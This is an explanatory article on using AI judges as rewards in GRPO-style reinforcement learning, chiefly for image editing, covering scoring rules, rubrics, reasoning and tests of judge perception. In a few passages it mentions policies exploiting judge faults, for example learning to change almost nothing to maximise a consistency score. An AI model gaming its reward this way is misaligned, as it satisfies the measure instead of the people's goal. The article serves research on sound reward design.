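# Reliability of AI judges as reward signals in online reinforcement learning

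## How an AI judge becomes the reward

Online reinforcement learning trains an AI model, called the policy, on outputs it generates during training. The policy answers a batch of prompts, something scores the answers, and the scores, called rewards, determine how the next update changes the policy. For some tasks, a short program can compute the reward by comparing a final number with an answer key or by running code against tests. No such program can determine whether a retouched photograph still shows the same person or whether a short story is good, so developers increasingly use another AI model to score tasks like these. An AI judge is any learned model whose score or verdict serves as the reward.

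Developers also use AI judges to compare finished models, where a wrong score does limited harm because it affects only the reported results. During training, a wrong score changes the policy, which then produces more of whatever earned that score.

### The training loop

A widely used form of the loop is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for a mathematics model. The policy answers each prompt several times (64 in *DeepSeekMath*), and the answers differ because it picks its words partly at random. The judge scores every answer, and the update makes answers that scored above the group's mean more probable and those below it less probable. The updated policy then answers the next batch of prompts. An older method, proximal policy optimization, needed a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected score. GRPO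 uses the group's mean as that estimate instead.

The quantity that drives the update is the group-relative advantage. For a group of n answers with rewards r₁ to rₙ, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. The sign of the advantage gives the direction of the push and its size gives the strength.

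Suppose the policy answers a question eight times and the judge accepts two answers (reward 1) and rejects six (reward 0). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each accepted answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each rejected one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. These figures use the population standard deviation, which divides by eight. The sample version divides by seven and gives +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice, along with group size and reward diversity, among the factors that affect how informative the estimate is. Some variants of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation.

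Subtracting the group's mean score removes any severity or leniency that the judge applies equally to every answer in the group. If the judge marks every answer two points too low, the mean also drops by two points and the advantages stay the same. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that a group in which every answer has the same score contributes nothing, however many of its answers were wrong.

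Two devices hold the update back. Clipping compares the probability of an answer under the updated policy with its probability under the policy that produced it, and removes the incentive for further change once that ratio leaves a narrow band around 1. The KL penalty works over the whole run. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions lie, and here the two belong to the policy and to a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy as it stood before training. In outline, the trainer maximises

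expected reward − β × KL(policy, reference model)

so a change in behaviour has to earn enough reward to pay for the distance it covers. The weight β was 0.04 for the model in *DeepSeekMath*. Developers adopted the penalty because a policy that optimises a learned reward too hard ends up serving the reward model's mistakes. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it is the judge that sets the direction, and a small move towards a fault that the judge likes costs no more than an equally small move towards a better answer.

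### Kinds of judge

At first, the judgments came from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy trains on those predictions (Wang, Tian and colleagues, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, 2026). Reinforcement learning from AI feedback kept the same mathematics but replaced the human raters with an AI model. This made it easier to produce many labels, but the reward inherited the labelling model's blind spots. Training on mathematics and programming then began to use programs that check answers directly, which works only where answers can be checked. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) explains that matching against a right answer fails for writing because good writing has to meet several requirements at once or is a matter of taste. The usual response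 is a rubric, a list of explicit criteria that a language model grades one by one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that the reward then depends heavily on the quality of the grader.

Today's judges differ in their inputs and outputs. One kind is a reward model trained on human preferences that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single score, with no explanation. It is usually trained with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Under this formula, a response that scores one point higher is preferred about 73% of the time. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so the scale's zero point is arbitrary, which suits a training loop that also uses only differences. In image editing, the leading judge of this kind is EditReward, which adds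 a small scoring layer to a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images). *SpatialReward* (Long, Yang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes such judges for showing no reasoning that anyone could inspect and for needing costly human labels.

A generative judge writes its assessment as text, normally some reasons followed by a score. It can be a general-purpose model with a suitable prompt or a model fine-tuned for judging. With a rubric, the reward is typically the sum of each criterion's score multiplied by its weight, as in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026). A generative judge can also compare two responses and pick the better one, but the training loop must then convert the comparison into a number.

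A verifier with a reference answer has an easier task, since it only has to decide whether a response agrees with a known solution. Simple rules can often do this, but they can fail when equivalent answers are written differently. For example, a program that compares strings of characters will treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. A language model can recognise that they are equal, but persuasive wording can also lead it to accept an answer that doesn't match the reference.

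One training run may use all of these. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model, describes rule-based checkers for logic and code and model-based verifiers for science and mathematics. The model-based verifiers beat a standard rule-based mathematics checker by 2.0% on average over 450 training steps. For tasks without a checkable answer, a generative reward model compares each response with a fixed reference response, and the model's confidence becomes a win rate. For research reports, a rubric judge marks each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied.

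### Judging an edited image

Judging image edits is unusual because the judge has to compare two images. The policy receives a source image and an instruction, such as "change the fabric to silk", and produces an edited image. The judge receives all three and must assess whether the fabric is now silk, whether everything else is unchanged, and whether the result looks like a real photograph.

Most judges in this field use a scoring scheme based on *VIEScore* (Ku, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), which rates semantic consistency and perceptual quality. Semantic consistency covers how well the edit carries out the instruction and how far it leaves the rest of the picture alone. Perceptual quality covers naturalness (light, shadow, distance) and freedom from artifacts such as distortions or blurred faces. Each of these four sub-scores runs from 0 to 10. Each part receives the lower of its two sub-scores,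 and the overall score is the geometric mean of the two parts (the square root of their product), so a high score on one count cannot make up for a bad failure on another. The judge rates perceptual quality from the edited image alone because, when GPT-4V, a vision-language model of 2023, was also given the inputs, its correlation with human quality ratings on text-guided edits fell from 0.43 to 0.23.

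Later judges keep the two parts and change the arithmetic. Long and colleagues take weighted averages within each part (0.6 for following the instruction and 0.4 for preserving the source, then equal weights for naturalness and artifacts) and combine the parts in a geometric mean that gives semantic consistency an exponent of 0.8. The difference is larger than it looks. Take two invented edits of the same picture, one that carries out the instruction very well but damages the surroundings, and one that does a middling job and leaves the surroundings mostly intact:

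| | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|
| Carries out the instruction | 9 | 6 |
| Leaves the rest alone | 4 | 7 |
| Naturalness | 8 | 8 |
| Freedom from artifacts | 9 | 9 |
| Overall, by the rule of Ku and colleagues | 5.66 | 6.93 |
| Overall, by the rule of Long and colleagues | 7.28 | 6.77 |

The two rules rank the edits in opposite orders, even though the sub-scores are the same. If these two edits made up the group, the policy would move in opposite directions under the two rules. To say whether either rule is right, someone must first decide which edit is better.

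*EditScore* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge of this type and used its scores as the reward for training OmniGen2, an image-editing model. The judge was a vision-language model fine-tuned on reasons and scores written by GPT-4.1, with the scale widened to 0–25. Each training step produced 288 images, 12 edits for each of 24 prompts, and queried the judge twice per image, or 576 times. Scoring took about 18 seconds on eight H100 graphics processors, roughly a fifth of the step. Humans could not check more than a tiny sample of the rewards at that volume.

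*VIEScore2* (Du, Ku and colleagues, 2026) extends the scheme. It keeps the two scores and their plain geometric mean, and adds a 16 × 16 grid on which the judge marks where the defects are. Its overall scores have a rank correlation of 0.601 with human scores (1 would mean the same order throughout), compared with 0.491 for Gemini-3-Flash, the best general-purpose model tested. Even at 0.601, the judge's ordering still differs considerably from the human one.

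### Errors and the gold measure

Deciding whether a judge's score is wrong requires a gold measure, which is a trusted measure of what the designer wants. It can be human ratings, a reference answer or a stronger check. Designers keep it out of the reward because a measure that the policy trains on soon stops being independent evidence. Choosing the gold measure involves a judgment about the goal. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, a correct final answer reached through faulty steps counts as a success if the designer wants correct answers and as an error if the designer wants valid reasoning.

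Gold measures also contain errors. Luo and colleagues had experts rank edited images for their benchmark. Experts who worked alone agreed fully on how well the edits preserved the rest of the image in 82.88% of cases. When experts worked in pairs and discussed the images, separate pairs agreed in 95.00% of cases.

If a judge simply accepts or rejects each output, its false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs it accepts, and its false-negative rate is the share of correct outputs it rejects. The same terms apply to judges that give graded scores, as in image editing, once there is a threshold for acceptance. Without a threshold, the natural way to count errors is by pairs of outputs that the judge ranks in the wrong order.

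Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, in which a language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. The effect of such error rates on training depends on how often the policy is right. If the policy solves 20 problems in 100, a language-model verifier with these error rates accepts about 17 correct answers and about 27 wrong ones, so most of the answers it rewards are wrong.

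Suppose that only one of the two accepted answers in the worked group of eight was correct. An accurate judge would have given that answer an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven −0.38 each. With the false positive, the correct answer and the wrong one both receive +1.73, so training reinforces them equally, and the correct answer's advantage is about a third smaller than it should be.

### What reliability has to mean

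A reliable reward therefore ranks the policy's own outputs correctly within each group throughout training.

The order of the judge's scores matters most because of the subtraction in the formula, so a harsh judge may still work perfectly well. Wang and colleagues define a misspecified reward as one that fails to preserve the ordering that the true objective would give. The distances between scores also affect the update, and a judge whose scores are all close together can provide little training signal even when the order is right. A judge whose average score matches the human average may also work badly if its errors differ between answers to the same prompt.

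Those answers come from a single model. The benchmark of Luo and colleagues, by contrast, draws its images from 11 editing systems, some much weaker than others. It is likely easier to tell a weak system's work from a strong one's than to rank twelve attempts by the same system at the same edit. Gupta and Joshi note that almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs, whereas the outputs keep changing during training.

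The policy's answers change in a direction that can make the judge less accurate. In one study in that survey, the same verifier, working without a reference answer, accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weak generator and 83% of those from a strong one. That comparison was made outside reinforcement learning, so it shows only what could happen during a run. *DeepSeekMath* noted that an old reward model might no longer suffice once the policy had changed, and tried a version of the loop that keeps retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers, with 10% of older data mixed in.

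## Choosing what the judge looks at and how it scores

Before testing a judge, a designer has to decide what input it receives in each call and what output it returns. These choices can change the same model's accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

### One output at a time or several together

A pointwise judge scores one output at a time, while a pairwise judge picks the better of two outputs for the same prompt. The trainer usually turns these picks into rewards by using each output's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins, as Pref-GRPO does for text-to-image models. Scoring a group of G outputs takes G pointwise calls, but comparing every pair takes G(G − 1)/2 calls. For the 24 groups of 12 edits in each training step of Luo and colleagues, that is 1,584 comparisons instead of 288 pointwise calls.

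Comparing outputs is often easier to get right than scoring them one at a time, because a pointwise judge has to keep the same standard across calls without seeing the other outputs. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared language models' scores for two answers with their own head-to-head choices, and attributed the disagreements to a poorly calibrated internal scale.

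Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, tested what this means for training. They trained a model to write research reports, eight per question, and changed only the way the judge's feedback became a reward. On Deep Research Bench, a set of long research tasks, the untrained model scored 32.13. After two passes through the data, the policies scored as follows:

| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
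| One overall score per report | 32.14 |
| Scores for each rubric criterion, combined into one reward | 41.20 |
| Scores for each rubric criterion, normalised separately (GDPO) | 50.71 |
| Win rate over all 28 pairs | 50.57 |
| Best tournament | 55.09 |

Pairwise rewards clearly beat the simple pointwise ones, but the pointwise method GDPO did just as well, so pointwise scoring seems to be weak partly because of how the scores are combined. In the best tournament, the judge read four reports at a time and sent two to the next round, and the trainer repeated the whole tournament eight times. That takes 24 calls instead of 28, though each call is longer. With three repeats, the same design scored only 46.04, so the results vary a lot between settings. The judge used in training also did the final evaluation, so the scores show how highly that judge rated each policy's reports, which a human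 reader might rate differently.

A judge can also rank a whole group of responses in one call. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) repeatedly ranked the same fixed responses this way and found a reward variance of 0.016, compared with 0.026 for pointwise scoring. The rewards were therefore more repeatable, but not necessarily more accurate.

Long and colleagues object that comparisons give no absolute score. GRPO's update doesn't need one, since it subtracts the group's mean, but without one developers can't tell from the reward whether the outputs are good or the policy is improving. Some output always ranks highest, even if every output in the group is bad, and the group's average win rate is one half whatever the quality. Yang and colleagues therefore didn't use the reward curve to decide whether training had converged.

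A judge can be trained on comparisons and still score one output at a time. Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Think Before You Score* with about 4,000 pairs of images. They first used a Bradley–Terry-style reward, which kept rising as the gap between the better and the worse image's scores widened, even when the order was already right. This made the scores drift towards the two ends of the scale. They then rewarded a score only if it was on the correct side of the other image's mean score by more than a set margin, with no extra reward for a wider gap. This is probably the better use of comparisons for image editing, where groups are large and every extra call means reading more images.

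### A number, a text or a probability

A judge with a numerical output layer, such as EditReward, can accurately judge what its labels cover. In the tests of Long and colleagues, EditReward ranked 83.2% of pairs correctly for instruction-following, compared with 68.3% for their own judge, which writes out its reasons. On overall quality the two were close, at 79.2% and 80.3%. But EditReward's human labels covered only instruction-following, and an editing model trained on its scores began to change parts of the picture it hadn't been asked to change. The labels caused this, so a numerical layer also trained on labels for preserving the rest of the picture might avoid the problem, though it would still give no reasons for its scores.

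Written judgments normally take longer to produce, but Long and colleagues measured their judge as 1.5 times faster than EditReward because it used more efficient serving software. A designer should therefore time both before ruling one out as too slow.

A third option uses a language model but reads its probabilities instead of its text. When the model is about to write a score, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and normally samples one. *UniWorld-V2* (2025), which trained several image-editing models, took the average of the possible scores, weighted by probability:

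score = Σ r × p(r), for r = 0, 1, …, 5

Suppose the model gives one edit a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and gives another a 90% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 3. Sampling will most often return a 4 for both, but the weighted averages are 4.4 and 3.9, which rank the first edit higher.

The same method works for a yes-or-no verdict, where the score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". According to *Auditing the Judge* (2026), sampling a verdict instead reduces this score to one bit, which creates many ties and loses most of the ranking information. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, and commercial services may return probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens.

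### Whether the judge should reason first

The evidence on reasoning appears to conflict. Luo and colleagues found that asking for reasons before the score raised the pairwise accuracy of EditScore-7B, their smallest judge, from 0.621 to 0.659. GPT-4.1 rose from 0.695 to 0.705 and GPT-5 from 0.741 to 0.755. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MT-EditFlow*, who trained models to carry out several edits in a row, found that a judge that reasoned came closer to human judgment but gave noisier scores. In *UniWorld-V2*, reasoning cut accuracy sharply. The three set-ups differ in several ways:

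| | Luo and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | *UniWorld-V2* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Fine-tuned on written reasons | General-purpose model with a prompt | General-purpose model with a prompt |
| Material | One edit | Three successive edits | One edit |
| Score | Written number, 0–25 | Written number, 1–5 | Probability-weighted average, 0–5 |
| Effect of reasoning | Accuracy up from 0.621 to 0.659 | Less bias, more noise, better training | Accuracy down from 74.74% to 63.40% |

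The way of reading the score probably matters most. When *UniWorld-V2* sampled a written score, reasoning raised accuracy slightly, from 60.82% to 62.37%. Reasoning lowered accuracy only for the probability-weighted score, which ended up almost level with the sampled one. This is probably because the written reasons already commit the model to a number, so nearly all the probability falls on that number and the average carries no more information than a sample.

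*UniWorld-V2* gives a different explanation: a model's own reasoning can bias its judgment and make it overlook small visual details. This may also happen, but it should have made the sampled scores worse too, and they improved.

In Huang and colleagues' tests, the judge that didn't reason sometimes gave high scores to poor edits. Reasoning moved the average score for poor edits closer to 1, the bottom of the scale, but made scores vary more between runs. The editing model did better when trained on the reasoning judge's noisier scores. This makes sense because random errors partly cancel out over many updates (and averaging repeated scores reduces them further), whereas steady leniency towards poor edits pushes the policy in the same direction each time.

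When judging text, small models benefit most clearly from reasoning. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and found that reasoning raised the average score on a multilingual benchmark from 75.57 to 84.45. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found that most judges became less consistent without reasoning, although on hard comparisons the strongest models managed without it or even improved.

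For a designer, this suggests trying a judge without reasoning if its probabilities are available, and asking for reasons if only its text is.

Showing the judge the reasoning behind an answer can make it accept more wrong answers. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), Qwen3-8B judged answers from DeepSeek-v3.1 with and without the reasoning that led to them. On one set of questions, seeing the reasoning raised the share of answers it accepted from 63.8% to 93.6%, although only about 36% were correct. The published figures imply that its false-positive rate rose from about 57% to 91%, while its false-negative rate fell from about 24% to 1%. A judge that only has to check final answers may therefore do better without seeing the reasoning.

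### How wide the scale should be

Luo and colleagues also varied the range of scores. The figures are pairwise accuracies for overall quality:

| Judge | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–25 | 0–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.691 | 0.701 | 0.705 | 0.689 |
| GPT-5 | 0.730 | 0.760 | 0.755 | not reported |
| EditScore-7B | 0.605 | 0.657 | 0.659 | 0.629 |

GPT-4.1 and EditScore-7B did best on a 0–25 scale, and GPT-5 did best on 0–20. The differences between 0–20 and 0–25 are weak evidence of which is better, because they come to about six pairs or fewer out of 1,238. EditScore-7B judged about 64 more pairs correctly at 0–20 than at 0–10. Some of that gain may come from ties, which count as errors in this test and become rarer on a wider scale. Luo and colleagues attribute the drop at 0–30 to the difficulty of predicting a number on so wide a scale.

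These results apply to scores that the judge writes out. A probability-weighted score can fall between whole numbers, so a 0–5 scale can be fine-grained enough. Pass-or-fail scores are often the worst choice for training. Huang and colleagues found that scores from 1 to 5 trained their editing model better than binary scores did.

### Combining the criteria

Long and colleagues used Luo and colleagues' benchmark to compare three ways of combining the sub-scores. Their own weighted geometric mean ranked 80.3% of pairs correctly. Ku and colleagues' minimum rule, which counts only the lower sub-score in each part, ranked 77.4% correctly, and the arithmetic mean of all sub-scores ranked 77.1% correctly.

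Consider an invented edit that follows the instruction very well (9 out of 10) but ruins the background (1), with 8 for both naturalness and freedom from artifacts. The table compares it with the same edit with its background intact (9):

| Rule | Background intact | Background ruined | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 8.49 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| Arithmetic mean | 8.50 | 6.50 | 2.00 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 8.79 | 6.19 | 2.61 |

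The most accurate rule penalizes the ruined background fairly lightly because it averages instruction-following and preservation, so a high score on one can offset a very low score on the other. An edit that scored 5 for instruction-following and 6 for preservation, with the same 8s otherwise, would score 5.84 overall and rank below the edit with the ruined background.

Under the minimum rule, the policy gets no credit for raising instruction-following from 3 to 9 if preservation stays at 1. In Long and colleagues' training runs, this rule fixed severe defects early and then stopped helping, while the weighted rule kept improving the policy. The comparison favored the weighted rule, though, because Long and colleagues tuned its weights on 2,000 separate examples, and the other two rules have no weights to tune. A designer who can't accept damaged backgrounds should choose a stricter rule,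 even if it is somewhat less accurate on average.

When a reward adds several scores, each score's influence on the policy may not match its weight in the formula. Huang and colleagues added a score for instruction-following to one for consistency, which measured how well the unedited regions were preserved. Within a group, the variance of the instruction score was about 5.8 times that of the consistency score, so instruction-following dominated the update. Computing a separate advantage for each criterion and then adding the advantages worked better.

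The criteria still have to be weighted carefully. With equal weights, consistency rose from 90.85% to 91.72%, but instruction-following fell from 56.07% to 50.44%. The policy had learned to change almost nothing, since that is the easiest way to preserve a picture.

### Rubrics and checklists

Rubrics and checklists split one broad judgment into many narrow ones. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) had a language model use a reference answer to write 7 to 20 items for each medical or scientific question and label each item essential, important, optional or a pitfall. A judge can grade the items one by one or read the whole list and give a single score.

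*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula for combining yes-or-no rubric items into a score. The score is the total weight of the desirable items an answer satisfies and the undesirable items it avoids, divided by the total weight of all items, ignoring minus signs in both totals. For example, a hypothetical medical rubric has three items: names the likely cause (weight 5), says when to seek help (3) and recommends an unsafe dose (−2). An answer that names the cause, omits the advice about seeking help and avoids the unsafe dose scores (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7.

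For image editing, Bai and colleagues use a judge that writes its own yes-or-no questions for each case before it scores. It looks at the edited image first, so it can ask about a defect that no fixed list would include. But two edits in the same group may then be scored on different questions, which makes their scores harder to compare.

A judge can still score inaccurately when each question is narrow. *Human-Aligned MLLM Judges for Fine-Grained Image Editing Evaluation* (Liu, Weingord and colleagues, 2026) splits the assessment of an edit into twelve factors, each scored from 1 to 7. Its judge scored edits higher than people did on every factor, but the gap varied widely. The judge averaged 5.87 against people's 5.69 for the smoothness of the transition between edited and unedited areas, and 6.52 against 5.33 for preserving the identity of people and objects. If the judge gives nearly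 every edit a high mark for identity, that factor has little influence on the ranking, whatever its weight.

A checklist can be worth using even when the judge's measured accuracy is unimpressive. Gupta and Joshi cite a checklist judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models on RewardBench, a standard test of judges, but trained better policies.

The rubric can also be misspecified. It may leave out something important, reward the wrong thing or set the weights badly, so that even a judge that applied it perfectly would rank the answers in the wrong order. If the medical rubric had no item about seeking help, for example, the answer above would earn full marks.

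Gupta and Joshi report that policies scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, when trained on rubrics written using reference answers, and 32.0 when the rubrics were written without them. Scores fell only gradually as rubrics became less complete, but reversing the criteria cut scores from 23.4 to 2.9.

To tell a bad rubric from a bad judge, a designer can ask trusted experts to grade a sample of answers with the rubric and, separately, to say which answers are better overall. If the experts' rubric totals favour the answers they consider worse overall, the rubric needs rewriting. If their totals match their overall preferences but the judge's totals don't, the problem is with the judge.

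## Testing whether the judge sees the difference

A judge with a good rubric and a suitable scale can still give a wrong score because it misses a visible error. Long and colleagues show an edited picture of a doctor and a patient in which the edit wrongly removed the doctor's mask and changed the patient's pose. EditScore, the judge that Luo and colleagues trained, missed both changes. If it scored a whole group of edits this way, an edit that removed the mask would get the same score as an otherwise equal edit that kept it, and training would not discourage the error.

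The perception gap is the difference between what is visible in the material and what the judge detects when it scores. A judge may be unable to detect a detail, or able to detect it but not use it in the score. These failures need different remedies, so a designer needs a test that separates them.

### Attention collapse

A vision-language model divides each image into small patches and turns each patch into a token. As the model writes its assessment, it gives every earlier token an attention weight that determines how much that token contributes to the next word. Models often put a lot of this weight on a few tokens, known as sinks, that carry little information.

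Long and colleagues claim that judges like EditScore, which should compare the edited image with the source, effectively assess the edited image alone because their attention to the source ends up in attention sinks. They call this attention collapse.

To measure it, they compared a baseline judge with their own judge, SpatialReward, on 776 samples from EditReward-Bench, the benchmark of Luo and colleagues. They took the attention that ran from the words of the judge's reasoning to each image and averaged it over the model's last five layers. They then mapped it onto a grid of 24 × 24 cells, scaled so that the 576 weights added up to 1. The entropy of the weights shows how widely the attention spreads:

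H = −Σ aᵢ ln aᵢ

where aᵢ is the weight of cell i. Entropy is 0 if all the weight falls on one cell, and about 6.36 (the natural logarithm of 576) if every cell has the same weight.

| Measure | Baseline | SpatialReward | Perfectly even attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy for the source image | 2.88 | 5.71 | 6.36 |
| Share of weight on the top tenth of cells | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Entropy difference between the two images | 3.48 | 1.16 | 0 |

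An entropy of 2.88 is what a judge would have if it spread its attention evenly over about 18 cells, and 5.71 corresponds to about 300. The two judges distribute their attention differently, but this doesn't prove that attention collapse causes wrong scores.

Concentrated attention can be good. A mask covers only a few cells, so a judge that attended exactly where the mask should be would also have low entropy. Evenly spread attention can mean that the judge isn't focused on anything in particular. The baseline's figures imply an entropy of about 6.36 for the edited image (2.88 + 3.48), which means its attention there is almost perfectly even and would count as excellent by entropy alone.

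The scaling also removes information about how much total attention the source image receives, which matters most for the claim. Because the weights for each image always add up to 1, the measures show only how attention is distributed within the source image. A judge could almost ignore the source and still get a high entropy for it.

Long and colleagues also measured how similar the attention maps were across samples. In the main text, they treat SpatialReward's higher correlation (0.12, against 0.04 for the baseline) as an improvement, but in the appendix they say that a low correlation is better.

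Finally, the two judges in the experiment differ in more than their attention. SpatialReward was trained on different data. It also writes out the coordinates of image regions, and this alone could change its attention maps. Showing that attention causes the errors would require changing the attention of a single judge and checking whether its scores improved.

A designer can test for source neglect more directly by replacing the source image with an unrelated photograph. A judge that compares the two images should give a very low score for preserving the source. If the score hardly changes, the judge is ignoring the source, whatever its attention maps look like. Passing this test only rules out complete neglect, since an unrelated photograph is much easier to detect than a missing mask.

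### Errors in comparing two images

Accuracy figures are better evidence than attention maps because they measure the judgments themselves. EditReward-Bench tests instruction-following and preservation of the source (which it calls consistency) separately. These are the pairwise accuracies that Luo and colleagues report:

| Judge | Following the instruction | Preserving the source |
|---|---|---|
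| GPT-5 | 0.777 | 0.669 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.673 | 0.602 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.703 | 0.560 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.540 | 0.435 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.458 | 0.325 |
| EditScore-7B, one pass | 0.592 | 0.591 |
| EditScore-7B, average of four passes | 0.722 | 0.720 |

All the general-purpose models are worse at judging preservation. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the need to compare input and output in detail. This is plausible, but some of the difference may come from the preservation pairs being harder. The two columns use different pairs of images, and preservation is also hard for people to judge, since experts who worked alone often disagreed about it.

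A judge's accuracy can also depend on the subject of the picture. On MER-Bench, a benchmark of image edits with several instructions each, Long and colleagues found that GPT-5's accuracy fell from 51.8% on general edits to 30.0% on fine details of faces. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored about the same on both (46.5% and 46.0%), so a weakness in one model may not appear in another.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B's accuracy at judging preservation is below 0.5, which Luo and colleagues describe as worse than random chance. This comparison is misleading because the benchmark leaves out pairs that the experts considered equal, so every tie the judge gives counts as an error. A judge that often gives equal scores can therefore fall below 0.5 even if it prefers the better image at least as often as the worse one.

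For example, a judge that gave equal scores on 13% of pairs and guessed on the rest would have an accuracy of 0.435, the same as Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Equal scores on 35% of pairs would explain the 0.325 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The accuracies alone don't show whether these models rank edits in the wrong order or just fail to tell them apart. This matters in training because a tie gives both edits the same advantage, while a reversal teaches the policy to prefer the worse one.

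EditScore-7B's results also suggest that ties and random noise explain many of the errors. Averaging four scores for each image raised its accuracy on preservation from 0.591 to 0.720 with the same judge and images. Averages are less noisy than single scores and rarely tie.

This improvement makes the strongest version of the attention-collapse claim hard to believe. If EditScore got no information from the source image, it would have to judge preservation from the edited image alone. It could sometimes do this, since a badly distorted background looks wrong without comparison, but probably not for 72% of pairs.

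### Seeing a fault and not counting it

*Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Park, Choi et al., 2026) presents a way to tell whether a judge misses a fault or sees it and ignores it. The judges scored written answers to questions about an image, as they would if the policy were a vision-language model learning to answer such questions.

The test used pairs of answers that described the image differently. Suppose a picture shows six blocks, two of them red, and the question is how many aren't red. The correct answer is four, because six minus two is four. The altered answer gives the total as seven blocks and so arrives at five. Its arithmetic is right, so a judge has to look at the picture to tell that the answer is wrong.

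Park and colleagues counted an error whenever the judge scored the altered answer at least as high as the correct one, so ties counted as errors here too. They then asked the judge directly about the visual fact (in this example, the number of blocks). If the judge answered incorrectly, they attributed the error to poor perception. If it answered correctly, it could see the fact but hadn't used it when scoring. They call the overall tendency to make these errors perceptual judgment bias.

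| Judge | Correct | Not seen | Seen but not used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Perception-Judge-Flex-7B | 85.7% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a general-purpose model, Flex-Judge-VL-7B was trained for judging, and Perception-Judge-Flex-7B is the version of Flex-Judge that Park and colleagues trained to reduce these errors. In all three, more than half of the errors were about facts that the judge could report correctly when asked, so better vision alone wouldn't fix those errors.

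Park and colleagues attribute them to anchoring, meaning that the judge relies on the answer's description instead of checking it against the image. A second comparison supports this explanation. When the altered answer also contained faulty reasoning, the untrained judges preferred the correct answer more than 80% of the time. When only the visual fact was wrong, their accuracy dropped by more than 10%. A judge can therefore do well on a test full of badly reasoned answers without closely checking the images.

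The direct question is an imperfect measure of what the judge saw while scoring. It points the judge to a detail it might not otherwise have examined, and a lucky guess also counts as seeing. Some "seen but not used" errors may therefore involve details the judge never examined while scoring. This matters little when choosing a remedy, because either way the designer has to make the judge check the detail before scoring.

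In image editing, where there is no written answer to mislead the judge, the instruction might have a similar effect. Given the instruction "change the fabric to silk", a judge may describe the fabric as silk based on the instruction rather than the image. It is not known whether this happens as often as with written answers, so an image-editing judge needs its own test.

### A test with minimal pairs

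Park and colleagues' method can be adapted to test any judge that scores images or answers about images. It uses minimal pairs, which are pairs of outputs that differ in only one visible way.

1. Collect good outputs from the starting policy and make a copy of each with one visible fault. In an edited image, change one region and leave all other pixels alone. In a written answer, change one visual fact and whatever follows from it, but keep the length and style. Ask people to confirm that the fault is visible and makes the output worse.
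2. Ask the judge about the fact directly, in a separate call so that the question can't influence the score. Use an open question. "What is the doctor wearing on his face in each picture?" is better than "Is the mask missing?", which suggests the answer and is easy to guess.
3. Have the judge score both outputs with the same prompt, image size and settings that it will use in training. Record whether the good output scored higher, the same or lower.
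4. Sort the pairs by both results.
5. Choose a remedy for the most common type of error, then repeat the test on new pairs.

A language model can help with the first step for written answers. Park and colleagues asked one to list three to six visual facts that mattered to the question but weren't stated in it, and then to rewrite the correct answer with some of these facts changed. They discarded any rewrite that still reached the correct final answer. They argue that models are better at writing subtle visual errors on request than at detecting them.

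In an invented example for an image-editing judge, the designer has 200 pairs, 50 for each of four faults: a changed face, a missing object, a wrong number of objects and a shifted background colour.

| Direct question (invented figures) | Good edit scored higher | Same score | Faulty edit scored higher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 128 | 22 | 10 | 160 |
| Answered wrongly | 14 | 20 | 6 | 40 |
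| Total | 142 | 42 | 16 | 200 |

The judge's accuracy is 71% if ties count as errors and 90% if they are left out. Counting ties, the judge made 58 errors. In 26 of them (13% of all pairs) it didn't see the difference, and in 32 (16%) it saw the difference but didn't use it. These two percentages each have a margin of error of about five points, so 200 pairs are too few to say which type of error is more common overall.

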